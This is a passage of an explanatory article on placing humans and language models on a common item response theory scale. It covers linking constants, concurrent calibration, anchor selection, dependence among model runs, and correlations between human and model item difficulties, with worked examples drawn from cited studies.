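The correlations were higher than those of two systems that predicted difficulty directly from the question's text, which reached about 0.27 on vocabulary and at most 0.19 on reading. The advantage on reading is convincing, but on vocabulary it was only 0.05, far less than the variation between repetitions. That variation isn't surprising, because each correlation was calculated from five questions.

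The slopes show whether the predictions were in human units, since accurate predictions in the right units would have a slope of 1. Uto and colleagues don't state which variable they regressed on which, but the text-based systems' predictions barely varied and had slopes near zero, which implies that they regressed predicted difficulty on human difficulty. Such a slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the predicted spread to the human spread. Dividing the mean slopes by the mean correlations gives a rough ratio of 0.7 for vocabulary and 2.3 for reading. The predicted reading difficulties were more than twice as spread out as the human ones, so a one-logit gap between two predictions did not mean a one-logit gap for people. The procedure uses the Rasch model, so it has no A to correct the mismatch.

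Some of the mismatch in reading may come from the tiny human sample, since two answers are too few to estimate a question's difficulty well. If Uto and colleagues used Bayesian estimation for the difficulties, as they did for the abilities, it would have pulled the human estimates towards the average and made the difficulties look less spread out than they are. Testing more people on each question would show whether the small sample contributes to the mismatch.

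The experiment also doesn't test B. Adding one logit to every predicted difficulty would change neither the correlation nor the slope, but it would raise every question by one logit relative to the human average. A claim about how far a problem lies beyond human ability therefore depends on B. To test B, researchers would also have to report the average difference between predicted and human difficulties.

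### Language models as common respondents

Language models can also link two human tests that share no items or test-takers. In 2025, a researcher at the National Board of Medical Examiners tried this using about 1,500 examinees' answers to about 220 multiple-choice questions from Step 2 of the US medical licensing exam. The researcher calibrated all the questions together and then split them into two artificial tests. The two tests were already on the same scale, so a perfect link would give A = 1 and B = 0.

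Three OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-4.1, read each question and predicted how likely a typical examinee was to answer it correctly. They did this for five levels of training, from first-year medical students to first-year residents. On each test, the researcher found the ability that best matched each set of predictions, averaged over 50 repetitions. This gave 15 abilities per test, one for each combination of model and training level. Mean/sigma linking then matched the means and standard deviations of these abilities instead of those of item difficulties. The predictions didn't have to be accurate for medical students, as long as each combination had the same ability on both tests.

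The slope A was never more than 0.03 from the correct value. The intercept B was less reliable, with an error that reached 0.11 when the tests' average difficulties differed by 0.25 and fell below 0.05 only when they differed by 0.10 or less. The 95% range for B was up to 0.45 wide, compared with less than 0.09 for A. An error of 0.11 is small in itself, but it is over two-fifths of the difference in difficulty that the link was supposed to correct for. The error probably arose because the models didn't lower their predictions enough on harder questions, so the same imaginary student appeared more able on the harder test. If the error kept growing in proportion to the difference in difficulty, a link across several standard deviations would be badly wrong, but the experiment didn't test gaps of that size.

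### Simulations with known differences

With real data, nobody knows the correct A and B for people and models, but in a simulation the researcher chooses the abilities and item parameters. *mixedsubjectsirt* (Kanopka, 2026) is software for adding language models' answers to small human samples when calibrating a test. One of its guides, *IRT Linking and Gradient Asymmetry*, simulates 400 people and 1,200 language models answering the same eight items. For the models, the items discriminate about 10% less and are somewhat easier on average, with random variation from item to item.

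In one of the two cases, the simulated people and models have the same distribution of ability, so the correct constants are A = 1 and B = 0. In the other, the models' abilities have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9, so A should be 0.9 and B should be 0.2.

| Method | A, same abilities | B, same abilities | A, models abler | B, models abler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
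| Mean/mean | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Mean/sigma | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Stocking-Lord | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

All three methods placed the models too high on the scale. The items were easier for the models than for humans of equal ability, and linking cannot distinguish this from higher ability. Sampling error added to the discrepancy because the human discrimination estimates were too high on average in this run.

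The choice of method made little difference. With equal abilities, the anchors' converted difficulties differed from their human estimates by about 0.23 (root mean square) under every method, and by around 0.4 for the worst item. The same A and B apply to every item, so they can't correct both an item that is too easy for models and one that is too hard.

The guide recommends mean/sigma over mean/mean linking for models whose abilities are less spread out than people's. Its results for that case don't support this. Both methods had an error of 0.148 in difficulty, and mean/mean had the smaller error in discrimination, 0.215 against 0.229. One run with eight items is too little evidence to rank the methods.

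The simulation also tested whether answers from 1,200 simulated models improve the estimates of the human item parameters. With an older estimation procedure, the models' answers made the discrimination estimates less accurate at every weight above zero, and none of the linking methods fixed this. The newer procedure that Kanopka recommends doesn't need linking, but in this run the models' answers barely improved its estimates, with the error falling from 0.2705 to 0.2696 at the best weight.

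### Choosing the anchors

Cook and Eignor's rule of thumb is that anchors should make up at least 20% of the test, or 100 anchors for a 500-item benchmark. More anchors help because their errors average out. Suppose A is known and the anchors' relative difficulties differ randomly between people and models, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The standard error of B is then 0.5/√n, or 0.25 with four anchors and 0.10 with 25. But if every anchor is easier for models by the same amount, adding more like them doesn't reduce the resulting error in B.

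Each anchor also needs enough answers from both groups. Robitzsch left out samples below 500 per group because 2PL estimates can become unstable. Cook and Eignor report that the SAT, a US college admissions test, typically used 2,500 to 3,000 examinees per item for the 3PL. Public leaderboards cover thousands of models, so human answers will often be scarcer, especially for problems only specialists can attempt.

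The anchors should also cover a wide range of difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the standard deviations in the mean/sigma formula consist mostly of estimation error, and A becomes close to arbitrary. The range must also suit both groups, because an anchor helps only if some members of each group solve it and others miss it. Such anchors are hard to find when the models are much more able than the people. One measure of this problem is the overlapping coefficient, the area that two ability distributions share. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) uses it to compare simulated examinees with real ones. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions. For the people and models in the four-anchor example, it is about 0.17 if both distributions are normal.

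Adding weaker models to the calibration can increase the overlap. Uto and colleagues suggest this because most of their reading systems were more able than the people, which can make the difficulty estimates for easy questions less accurate. The weaker models miss some of the anchors and the stronger ones solve some of the hard problems, so their combined responses help place both sets of items on one scale. This works only if each item's difficulty relative to the others is the same for weak and strong models.

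If the weak and strong models have separate calibrations, researchers can link them in a chain, using formulas that Battauz gives. Suppose the weak models' scale converts to human units with A = 2 and B = 4, and the strong models' scale converts to the weak models' scale with A = 0.5 and B = 3. A model with ability θ on the strong models' scale then has ability 2 × (0.5θ + 3) + 4 = θ + 10 in human units. The chain lets researchers link strong models that solve every human anchor, but an error in any link carries through to the final result.

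Cook and Eignor advise that anchors should mirror the tests in both content and statistical properties, such as difficulty. For problems beyond human ability, researchers can match the content by choosing anchors from the same field that call for similar reasoning, but they can't match the difficulty, because people have to be able to solve some of the anchors. Even hundreds of anchors from school algebra would be a poor basis for placing research problems in topology on the scale.

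A few anchors on an unusual topic, like the two malware items in the Korean survey, can also shift the link. Song and Hong compared the survey's items individually by re-estimating their difficulties from the language model's answers. They set the average difficulty to 0 and held the boundaries between answer categories at their human values. This picks out items that don't follow the general pattern, but it can't detect a shift that all the items share. Statistical methods for choosing anchors have the same limitation when the ability gap is unknown.

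Finally, the models must not have seen the anchors in training. Testing agencies write new versions of their exams partly so that nobody knows the questions in advance, but models may have trained on any item ever published. Suppose leaked answers make all four anchors in the example 0.5 easier on the model scale, while the hard problem is new. The anchors' model difficulties become −3, −2.5, −2 and −1.5. A is still 2, but B rises from 4 to 5, so the hard problem's estimated difficulty on the human scale is 7 instead of 6. The anchors still fit the link perfectly, so their difficulties would not reveal the leak. Published items with existing human calibrations are the cheapest anchors to use, but also the most likely to have leaked. Writing new items and giving them to people and models before publishing them is safer.

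## Fitting people and models together

Concurrent calibration puts the answers of people and models in one response table and fits a single item response model to all of them, whereas linking starts from two finished calibrations. Each item gets one difficulty and one discrimination, whoever answered it, so all the estimates are on the same scale and there is no need to calculate A and B.

### One likelihood with two ability distributions

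If people and models both answer a set of shared items but only the models attempt some harder problems, the people's responses to those problems are left blank and add nothing to the likelihood. *IRT Equating using mirt*, an online tutorial, describes this as treating the unanswered items as missing at random. That assumption is safe when the researcher decides in advance who gets which items. If people could skip the problems they expected to miss, the remaining answers would make those problems look too easy.

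The two groups share item parameters, but each has its own distribution of ability. With people indexed by i and models by k, the likelihood is

L = ∏ᵢ ∫ Lᵢ(θ) φ(θ; 0, 1) dθ × ∏ₖ ∫ Lₖ(θ) φ(θ; μ, σ) dθ

Lᵢ(θ) is the probability of person i's full set of answers at ability θ, and φ is a normal curve with the mean and standard deviation shown. The integral averages that probability over all abilities, giving more weight to common ones. Setting the people's mean to 0 and their standard deviation to 1 puts the scale in human units. The software then estimates the models' mean μ and standard deviation σ together with the item parameters. In the four-anchor example, the estimates would be μ = 4 and σ = 2. These equal the linking constants B and A, because each separate calibration gave its own group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

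Some software can't estimate a separate ability distribution for each group. Hanson and Beguin (1999), in *Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters*, give BILOG as an example and consider it unsuitable for concurrent calibration when the groups differ in ability. Fitting one normal distribution to everyone treats strong models as unusually able members of the same population as people, which pulls their ability estimates towards the common mean. The difficulty estimates for hard problems that only models answered are then too low.

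### Which group sets which parameters

In a joint fit, each group influences an item's estimates roughly in proportion to how much information its answers provide. For example, in a 1PL with a = 1, the estimated difference in difficulty between two shared items depends only on the test-takers who solved one and missed the other. Suppose 900 people solved only item 1 and 300 solved only item 2, so for people item 2 is harder by ln(900/300), or 1.10 logits. Among 40 models, six solved only item 1 and six solved only item 2, so for models the items are equally hard. The pooled estimate is ln(906/306), or 1.09 logits, so the models have almost no effect on it.

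If the example also includes a hard problem that only the models attempted, people's answers to the shared items still affect its estimated difficulty. For each shared item, nine models solved it and missed the hard problem, and three did the reverse. The models' answers alone would place the hard problem 1.10 logits above both shared items. The joint fit can't reproduce this, because people's answers have already set the shared items 1.09 logits apart. As a compromise, it places the hard problem about 1.7 logits above item 1 and 0.6 above item 2.

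The precision is also uneven. The pooled difference between the shared items has a standard error of 0.07 logits. The difference between the hard problem and one shared item has a standard error of 0.67 logits, and recruiting another thousand people would not reduce it.

With thousands of people and tens of models, concurrent calibration is therefore close to calibrating the shared items on people, holding those parameters fixed, scoring the models, and then estimating the hard problems' parameters from the models' answers. With 100 people and the 5,000 or so models on a public leaderboard, the people's average and spread would still define the zero and the unit, but the models' answers would determine how the shared items are spaced. The scale would then be in human units, but it would not show which items people find hard.

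Analysts who link separate calibrations can choose how much weight to give each anchor. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* notes that weighting anchors by their number of responses approximates concurrent calibration. In a joint fit, an analyst can similarly weight the groups by multiplying one group's log-likelihood by a constant. No constant is neutral, because it affects how much each group influences the estimated difficulties when the groups disagree.

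### Comparing joint and separate calibration

When the shared items behave the same way in both groups, a joint fit (concurrent calibration) usually has a small advantage over separate calibration because it uses all the answers at once. Hanson and Beguin simulated two 60-item mathematics tests with 10 or 20 items in common and 1,000 or 3,000 test-takers each. The groups' mean abilities were either equal or one standard deviation apart. Concurrent calibration gave less error more often than not, but they did not think the evidence justified abandoning separate calibration. They also describe a 1998 study by Kim and Cohen in which separate calibration was more accurate when few items were shared, though that study used different software for the two methods.

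Both simulated groups were large, and every shared item had the same true parameters in each group, so the results cover the best case for a joint fit. Even then, most of the concurrent runs in one of the two programs did not fully converge when the groups were one standard deviation apart. The gap between people and models could easily be larger.

The ranking of methods changes when item parameters differ between groups. Robitzsch (2021), in *A comparison of linking methods for two groups*, simulated a 2PL in which difficulties and discriminations varied randomly between the groups. Mean/mean linking was among the best methods, while concurrent calibration and fixing item parameters at one group's values did worse. Without this variation, the methods barely differed. Robitzsch also proved that mean/mean linking converges on the correct group difference if the random variation averages zero.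 Mean/mean linking probably does better because it weights all shared items equally, so their differences can cancel, whereas concurrent calibration gives the most informative items the most weight.

Separate calibration also makes disagreement between people and models easier to see. In the example above, it would give a gap between the shared items of 1.10 logits for people and zero for models. The joint fit gives a single gap of 1.09 logits for both. To find the disagreement after a joint fit, the analyst has to compare the models' actual answers with the fitted curves or let some items have different parameters in each group.

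A test that draws on several skills complicates linking further. *Effect of noncompensatory multidimensionality on separate and concurrent estimation* (2001) simulated tests on which strength in one skill could not make up for weakness in another. Multidimensionality changed how separate and concurrent estimation compared, and the size of the bias depended on the type of multidimensionality. One response is to estimate several abilities at once.

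### CAIMIRA and several skills at once

*Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé III and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extensive joint fit of people and AI systems so far. It analyses more than 300,000 answers from 155 trivia players and about 70 AI systems with a method called CAIMIRA. The questions came from quizbowl, a game in which each question reveals a series of clues, usually five, from hardest to easiest. Each additional clue created a new item, for a total of 3,042.

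CAIMIRA gives every test-taker a skill s and every item a difficulty d on each of several dimensions. Each item also has a set of relevance weights r, which are positive and sum to 1. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−Σ r·(s − d)])

where the sum runs over the dimensions. Suppose there are two dimensions and two questions, both with difficulties of 1 and 0 but with different weights. A person and a model have opposite strengths:

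| Test-taker | Skills | P with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | P with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 and 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Model | 0.5 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The first question is harder for the model and the second is harder for the person, even though the item parameters are the same for both. On a one-dimensional scale, this pattern would violate invariance. With more than one dimension, a difference in skills explains the pattern, but each question no longer has a single difficulty.

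Gor and colleagues used five dimensions because adding more barely improved predictions. People did best on "abductive recall", which means working out a specific answer from indirect clues, often about fictional characters and events. On these questions they surpassed GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest systems in the study. Large language models often beat people on history and events, where the clues pointed more directly to people and places. Humans and language models both did well on scientific facts. Systems that could search for documents had an advantage on questions with complicated wording but a close match to a Wikipedia page.

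Most of the 155 players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined them into 20 human "agents": five individuals and five groups each of 5, 10 and 15 players. When several members of a group had answered the same question, the group's response was the majority answer. If 15 players each had an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority would be right 95% of the time. The number of members who answered the same question was probably much smaller than 15, but a group can still look more able than its members. Gor and colleagues write that GPT-4-Turbo matched individual people on complex abductive questions, so some of the human lead may come from the groups.

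The players' records are also more consistent than real answers would be. If a player solved a question after the second clue, the researchers marked every later item from that question as correct, and if a player answered wrongly, they marked the earlier items as incorrect. This is reasonable for estimating when a player knows the answer. But items that share clues are not locally independent, and under this rule a player can never be recorded as solving a harder item and missing an easier one from the same question. The 300,000 answers therefore carry less information than 300,000 independent answers would.

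CAIMIRA's scale also isn't in human units. It sets the average difficulty on each dimension to zero and uses a penalty to pull skills towards zero, so a skill of 2 doesn't mean two human standard deviations above average. The method calculates difficulty and relevance from the text of each question and its answer, so it can assign values to questions that nobody has attempted. Those values are predictions from wording, and they would be extrapolations for a problem far harder than any in the data. The questions had been public since 2011, and Gor and colleagues caution that near-perfect scores could reflect exposure during training.

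### Adding models to a small human sample

Some researchers add models to a calibration to save the cost of recruiting people. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, tested this on 20 college algebra questions that at least 99 US students had answered. They ran six language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 150 times each. They fitted a Rasch model to different mixtures of answers and compared the resulting question difficulties with those from the full human sample.

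For each of 50 students, the researchers found the model run with the most similar answers. One mixture used these 50 runs directly. Other mixtures drew new runs in proportion to how often each language model had appeared among the matches.

| Answers used | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Error (RMSE, logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 50 people and 50 matched runs | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
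| 50 people and 50 resampled runs | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 100 resampled runs | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.78 |

Resampling raised the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the items, from 0.89 to 0.93. This gain is small for 20 items, since moving one question down seven places lowers the coefficient by about 0.04. The 50 people were also part of the full human sample used as the benchmark, which makes their agreement with it higher than new students' would be.

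Meanwhile, the error in the difficulties grew. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the resampled pool's lower average ability, −0.29, which shifted every item by the same amount. The size of the shift implies that they calibrated the pool as one group, and separate means for people and models would have removed it. But the shift explains only part of the increase, because removing it would still leave an error of √(0.71² − 0.29²), or 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the 50 people alone. The mixture therefore improved the order of the items but made the result worse for a linked scale, where distances matter.

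*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) also lists work by Ebara and colleagues (2026) among the precedents for comparing people with AI and calibrating them jointly. Joint calibration needs enough people to define the human scale. With only three people, the 95% interval for the population's standard deviation would run from about half to more than six times the observed value, even if they were a random sample from a normal distribution. Saying that a model is two human standard deviations above the average would then mean very little.

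### Why repeated runs are not new test-takers

Running a model many times adds rows to the response table but, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, no independent respondents. In their method, all runs of a fixed model share one ability. If a model answers an item correctly in 105 of 150 runs, the item response model treats this as 105 successes in 150 trials by one test-taker. The runs help establish how often that model solves the item, but not whether the item is equally hard for other models.

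Counting repeated answers from one model as separate test-takers can greatly understate the standard error of an item's difficulty. Suppose four models each answer an item 150 times with a success rate near one half. An analyst who counts 600 independent test-takers would report a standard error of 1/√(600 × 0.25), or about 0.08 logits. But suppose the item's difficulty also varies between models, beyond what their overall abilities predict, with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The correct standard error is then √(1/4 + 4/600), or about 0.51. One answer from each of 40 models would give a smaller standard error, √(1/40 + 4/40), or about 0.35, with a fifteenth as many answers.

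Liu and colleagues reported that estimated abilities had a standard deviation of 0.98 among people and between 0.29 and 0.58 within each language model, and concluded that the models had narrow ability distributions. However, on a 20-item test with difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 2, ability estimates for a test-taker whose ability never changed would have a standard error of about 0.5 logits. The spread within each model could therefore be entirely measurement noise around a single ability.

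Takayama and Shimizu propose learning more efficiently from one model by using the probability it assigns to the correct option on a multiple-choice question. Some systems make this probability available, and it can replace many repeated runs. The method combines these probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong answers, assuming that both have the same expected value. In simulations, adding models with probability data improved item calibration more efficiently than adding models with right-or-wrong data. Adding noisier right-or-wrong answers to an already precise sample could increase the error when every observation had equal weight.

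Real data from two public evaluations of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, challenged the assumption. Takayama and Shimizu combined the records and found that models' estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two testing protocols. Differences in how people and models take a test, such as time limits or access to tools, could cause similar shifts.

### A small sample of relatives

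Different models are not fully independent test-takers either, because those that share a base model or training data tend to miss the same items. CAIMIRA's sample included document-search systems that differed mainly in whether they returned one, three, five or ten results. Under a standard formula, n test-takers in clusters of m, with a correlation of r between errors on an item within each cluster, provide as much information about that item as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent test-takers. If 70 systems formed 14 families of five with a correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much information as about 23 independent systems.

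Takayama and Shimizu calculate standard errors that allow for dependence among one model's answers, but not for dependence between models. Treating each family of related models as one cluster would be more cautious, but it would leave very few clusters, and developers don't always disclose which models are related.

The lack of a defined population of models matters most for μ and σ, which describe only the models in the table. It matters less for item difficulties because, if the item response model is correct, an item has the same difficulty whichever models attempt it, though their abilities must vary enough to estimate it.

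That variation is often missing. Suppose all the models have the same ability and 20% of them solve a hard item. Under the 2PL, a(b − θ) must then be about 1.39. The item could be 0.7 logits above the models with a discrimination of 2, or 2.8 logits above them with a discrimination of 0.5. Both cases fit the data equally well. If the models instead form a strong cluster and a weak one, and every strong model solves an item while every weak one misses it, the item's difficulty could be almost anywhere in the gap between the clusters, and its estimated discrimination grows without limit.

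In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) showed how unstable discrimination estimates can be even with a fairly large sample. They calibrated eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 language models, counting a safe response as correct. They split the models into two halves, chose the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checked them in the other. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, these items retained only 28% and 38% of their discrimination, so much of their apparent advantage was due to chance. Adding prior distributions that discouraged extreme values raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

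Priors like these are sensible for small samples, but they can strongly affect the estimated difficulty of the hardest items, such as those that only two or three models solve.

### Shaping simulated examinees

Another response to a narrow sample is to make a model imitate a wider range of people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* tried this in July 2026 with a 15-item test on subtracting fractions, which 536 middle-school students had taken. Wenjie Zhou, Yunting Liu and colleagues told the language model which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each simulated student had mastered, giving 32 possible profiles.

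Eight model configurations each produced 536 answer sheets under three conditions. In the first, the models received no profile and were asked for a typical examinee's answers. In the second, all 32 profiles were drawn with equal probability. In the third, profiles were drawn according to their estimated frequency among the real students. The table shows four of the eight configurations. Overlap is the shared area of the simulated and human ability distributions, and error is the RMSE of the simulated difficulties in logits.

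| Configuration | Overlap: no profile | Equal | Matched | Error: no profile | Equal | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (thinking) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 3.96 | 1.40 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (thinking) | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 6.31 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 5.95 | 1.07 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 4.50 | 4.56 | 3.78 |

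Without profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different answer patterns in 536 attempts, and 64% of the attempts were perfect. With equally likely profiles, it produced 133 patterns, while the students produced 267. Some models did not perform as their profiles specified. When told that a student had mastered all five skills, Qwen 3.5 27B still reached only about the human average. DeepSeek's simulated students scored higher than their profiles implied, so assigning profiles at the human frequencies, which put a third of the sample at full mastery, reduced its overlap with the human students.

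The profile frequencies in the matched condition came from the same 536 students whose data defined the target item difficulties, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for a population without test data. The equal condition is a fairer test, and it still reduced the error to between 1.07 and 1.40 logits for the three reasoning configurations in the table. That might be useful for sorting new school questions before a trial with students.

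A capable model can imitate weaker students by giving wrong answers on purpose, which creates the spread that a calibration needs at the bottom of the scale. This offers little help with problems beyond human ability, because a model can't imitate an examinee who solves problems that the model can't. Calibrating those problems requires models that really differ in ability.

### Testing the estimation software

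Even with a suitable item response model, the software may not recover the parameters. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions, based on the item parameters and ability distributions of six language-model benchmarks. They generated answers from three item response models and compared four estimation tools. The two classical tools were marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over ability as in the formula above, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters. The other two were variational inference, a faster approximation, and a neural network.

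The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable tools could handle the size but gave unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Both problems can arise in a joint fit of people and models, which can combine a long benchmark with a small, clustered sample of models. One option is to calibrate fewer items, keeping the anchors and the hard problems of interest.

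*Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that Jiang and colleagues found poor recovery of item parameters with 30 test-takers, and it follows their advice to check recovery by simulation. An analyst first fits the real data and treats the estimates as the true values. The analyst then uses them to generate new answers for the same numbers of people and models, leaves the same cells empty, and fits the new data. Repeating this many times shows how far the estimates typically fall from the true values. If the estimated difficulty of a hard problem varies by 2 logits between repetitions, the estimate from the real data is no more precise than that.

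The basic check assumes that each item has the same parameters for people and AI models, so it can't show what happens when that assumption is wrong. An analyst can test this by making some simulated items harder or easier for the AI models and still fitting the shared-parameter model. In the simplest case, the hard problems' estimated difficulties shift along with the AI models' estimated abilities, and the fit does not reveal the shift.

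## Whether items keep the same order of difficulty

If items have the same parameters for people and models, the difficulties from two separate calibrations should fall on a straight line, apart from estimation error, and their correlation should be close to 1. Researchers can check this without linking the scales, because a correlation doesn't depend on either scale's zero or unit. Most studies report the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the items. Some report the Pearson correlation, which also depends on how close the points are to a straight line.

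Published correlations between item difficulty for people and for models range from about zero to above 0.8. Some of this spread reflects real differences between people and models, but much of it comes from differences in how studies measured difficulty.

### Models' answers and models' predictions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared 21 language models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, with students on four sets of questions that real test-takers had answered. The sets contained 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), each answered by over 300 medical students; 793 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English; and 2,723 SAT questions. The USMLE and Cambridge questions had numerical difficulty values, but the SAT questions were only labelled easy, medium or hard.

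The researchers obtained two measures of difficulty from the models. For the first, the models answered the test questions, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model to the right and wrong answers of all 21. For the second, each model was given a question with its correct answer and predicted how difficult students would find it. Only the first is a calibration on models, because the second measures how well a model predicts what students find difficult. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each measure with human difficulty.

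| Questions | Models' answers, pooled | Predictions, average model | Predictions, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

Li and colleagues conclude that difficulty estimated from models' answers matches human difficulty even less closely than the models' predictions of difficulty do. This is true when the answers are compared with the best predictor on each test, but the pooled answers matched human difficulty about as well as the average model's predictions did.

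A model's predictions of difficulty are also only weakly related to which questions it gets wrong. In pairs of one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the model had predicted a higher difficulty for the one it got wrong only 56% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Accurate predictions of human difficulty are therefore no reason to think that a model's own answers fit the human scale.

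*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested models' judgments of difficulty separately from their own answers, using the same USMLE questions and 528 from the PANCE, the certifying exam for US physician assistants. When models judged which of two questions was harder, the best model's judgments correlated 0.42 with human difficulty on the USMLE and 0.44 on the PANCE. When 13 models answered the questions, the highest correlation between one model's right and wrong answers and human difficulty was only 0.27 on each exam. The probability a model assigned to the correct option was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.33 on the USMLE and 0.39 on the PANCE. These figures are slightly inflated because each is the highest of several models on the same questions. Still, the 0.33 from one model's probabilities is well above the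 0.13 from 21 models' pooled answers to USMLE questions.

### Field-tested difficulty and its substitutes

Kordi and colleagues had no answers from people, so they correlated item difficulty for models with substitutes for human difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and question length. The correlations were weak, mostly between -0.3 and 0.3. They were weakly positive on ARC, a set of school science questions, and mostly zero or negative on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark. A third-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving was among the hardest tenth for models, while an eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam was among the easiest tenth.

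Such substitutes may also match human difficulty poorly. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 12,038 USMLE questions in which no single text feature correlated more than about 0.11 with difficulty for examinees. Suppose grade level correlates 0.4 with human difficulty, and human difficulty correlates 0.8 with model difficulty. If grade level is related to model difficulty only through human difficulty, we should expect grade level and model difficulty to correlate at only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

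In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calibrated 2,000 difficult mathematics questions on 35 models. They compared the results with difficulty levels based on a rating standard for competition problems from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company. The correlation between difficulty level and the models' average accuracy at that level was −0.52, which is negative as expected because accuracy should fall as difficulty rises. But this figure appears to rest on only ten levels, and a correlation of that size from ten points has a 95% interval from about −0.86 to 0.17. Across individual questions, the rated level correlated 0.34 with IRT difficulty, which is the figure to compare with the other studies. The ratings are also judgments about the problems, not records of how many people solved them.

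### When models solve nearly everything

For 76% of the 667 USMLE questions, at least 19 of the 21 models (90%) answered correctly. When every model answers every question, a question's estimated difficulty in the Rasch model depends only on how many models solved it. These roughly 500 questions could therefore take only three difficulty values, for 19, 20 or 21 correct answers, so the calibration could hardly order them. The models' answer probabilities help because they can separate a question that a model answers with 99% confidence from one it answers with 60%.

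This loss of detail probably doesn't explain the whole result. Of the third of questions that medical students found hardest, 70% were solved by at least 19 models, only slightly below the 76% for all questions. If both sets of difficulties were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 between them would make that share about 57%. The actual share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. Unless the models' mistakes were mostly random, the questions that several models get wrong are largely different from the ones that medical students find hard. In SAT mathematics, by contrast, 55% of all questions were solved by at least 19 models, but only 32% of those hardest for students were.

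Tan and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on an item with the item's difficulty for children, separately for each of the six tasks in LEVANTE-bench. They could not calculate a correlation in mathematics for the two models with perfect scores, because those models' accuracy did not vary across items. The other correlations were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models.

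Making a model's answers more varied can raise the correlation between human and model item difficulties. On the fraction test in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, the Spearman correlation for Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning was 0.24 without skill profiles, 0.86 with equally likely profiles and 0.90 with profiles matched to the real students. But the researchers also supplied part of the human order through the profiles, because a model that is told a student can't borrow from a whole number will miss the questions that require borrowing. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's own mistakes follow that order.

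A narrow range of human difficulty has a similar effect, which statisticians call range restriction. Kordi and colleagues' MATH questions, for instance, all came from Level 5, the hardest. If r is the correlation across the full range of items, and u is the standard deviation of human difficulty in the selected items divided by that in the full set, the correlation among the selected items is

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

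With r = 0.8 and half the original spread, the formula gives a correlation of 0.4 / √0.52, or 0.55, even though no item has changed. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout.

Mixing very different kinds of items raises the correlation between human and model difficulties. In LEVANTE-bench, the order of difficulty of the six tasks was fairly similar for children and the more capable models, even though the correlations within tasks were small. A single correlation across all the items could therefore be fairly high but give little information about the order within any one task.

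### Unreliable difficulty estimates

Estimation error in either set of difficulties also weakens the correlation. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human difficulties × reliability of model difficulties)

The reliability of a set of estimates is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between items rather than from estimation error.

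Suppose true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit in both groups, and treat the members of each group as equally able. If 300 people answer an item and 70% solve it, its difficulty has a standard error of 1/√(300 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 0.13 logits. If this is typical of the items, the human difficulties have a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.13²), or 0.98. If 21 models answer it and 95% solve it, the standard error is 1/√(21 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 1 logit, and the reliability is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as

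0.8 × √(0.98 × 0.5) = 0.56

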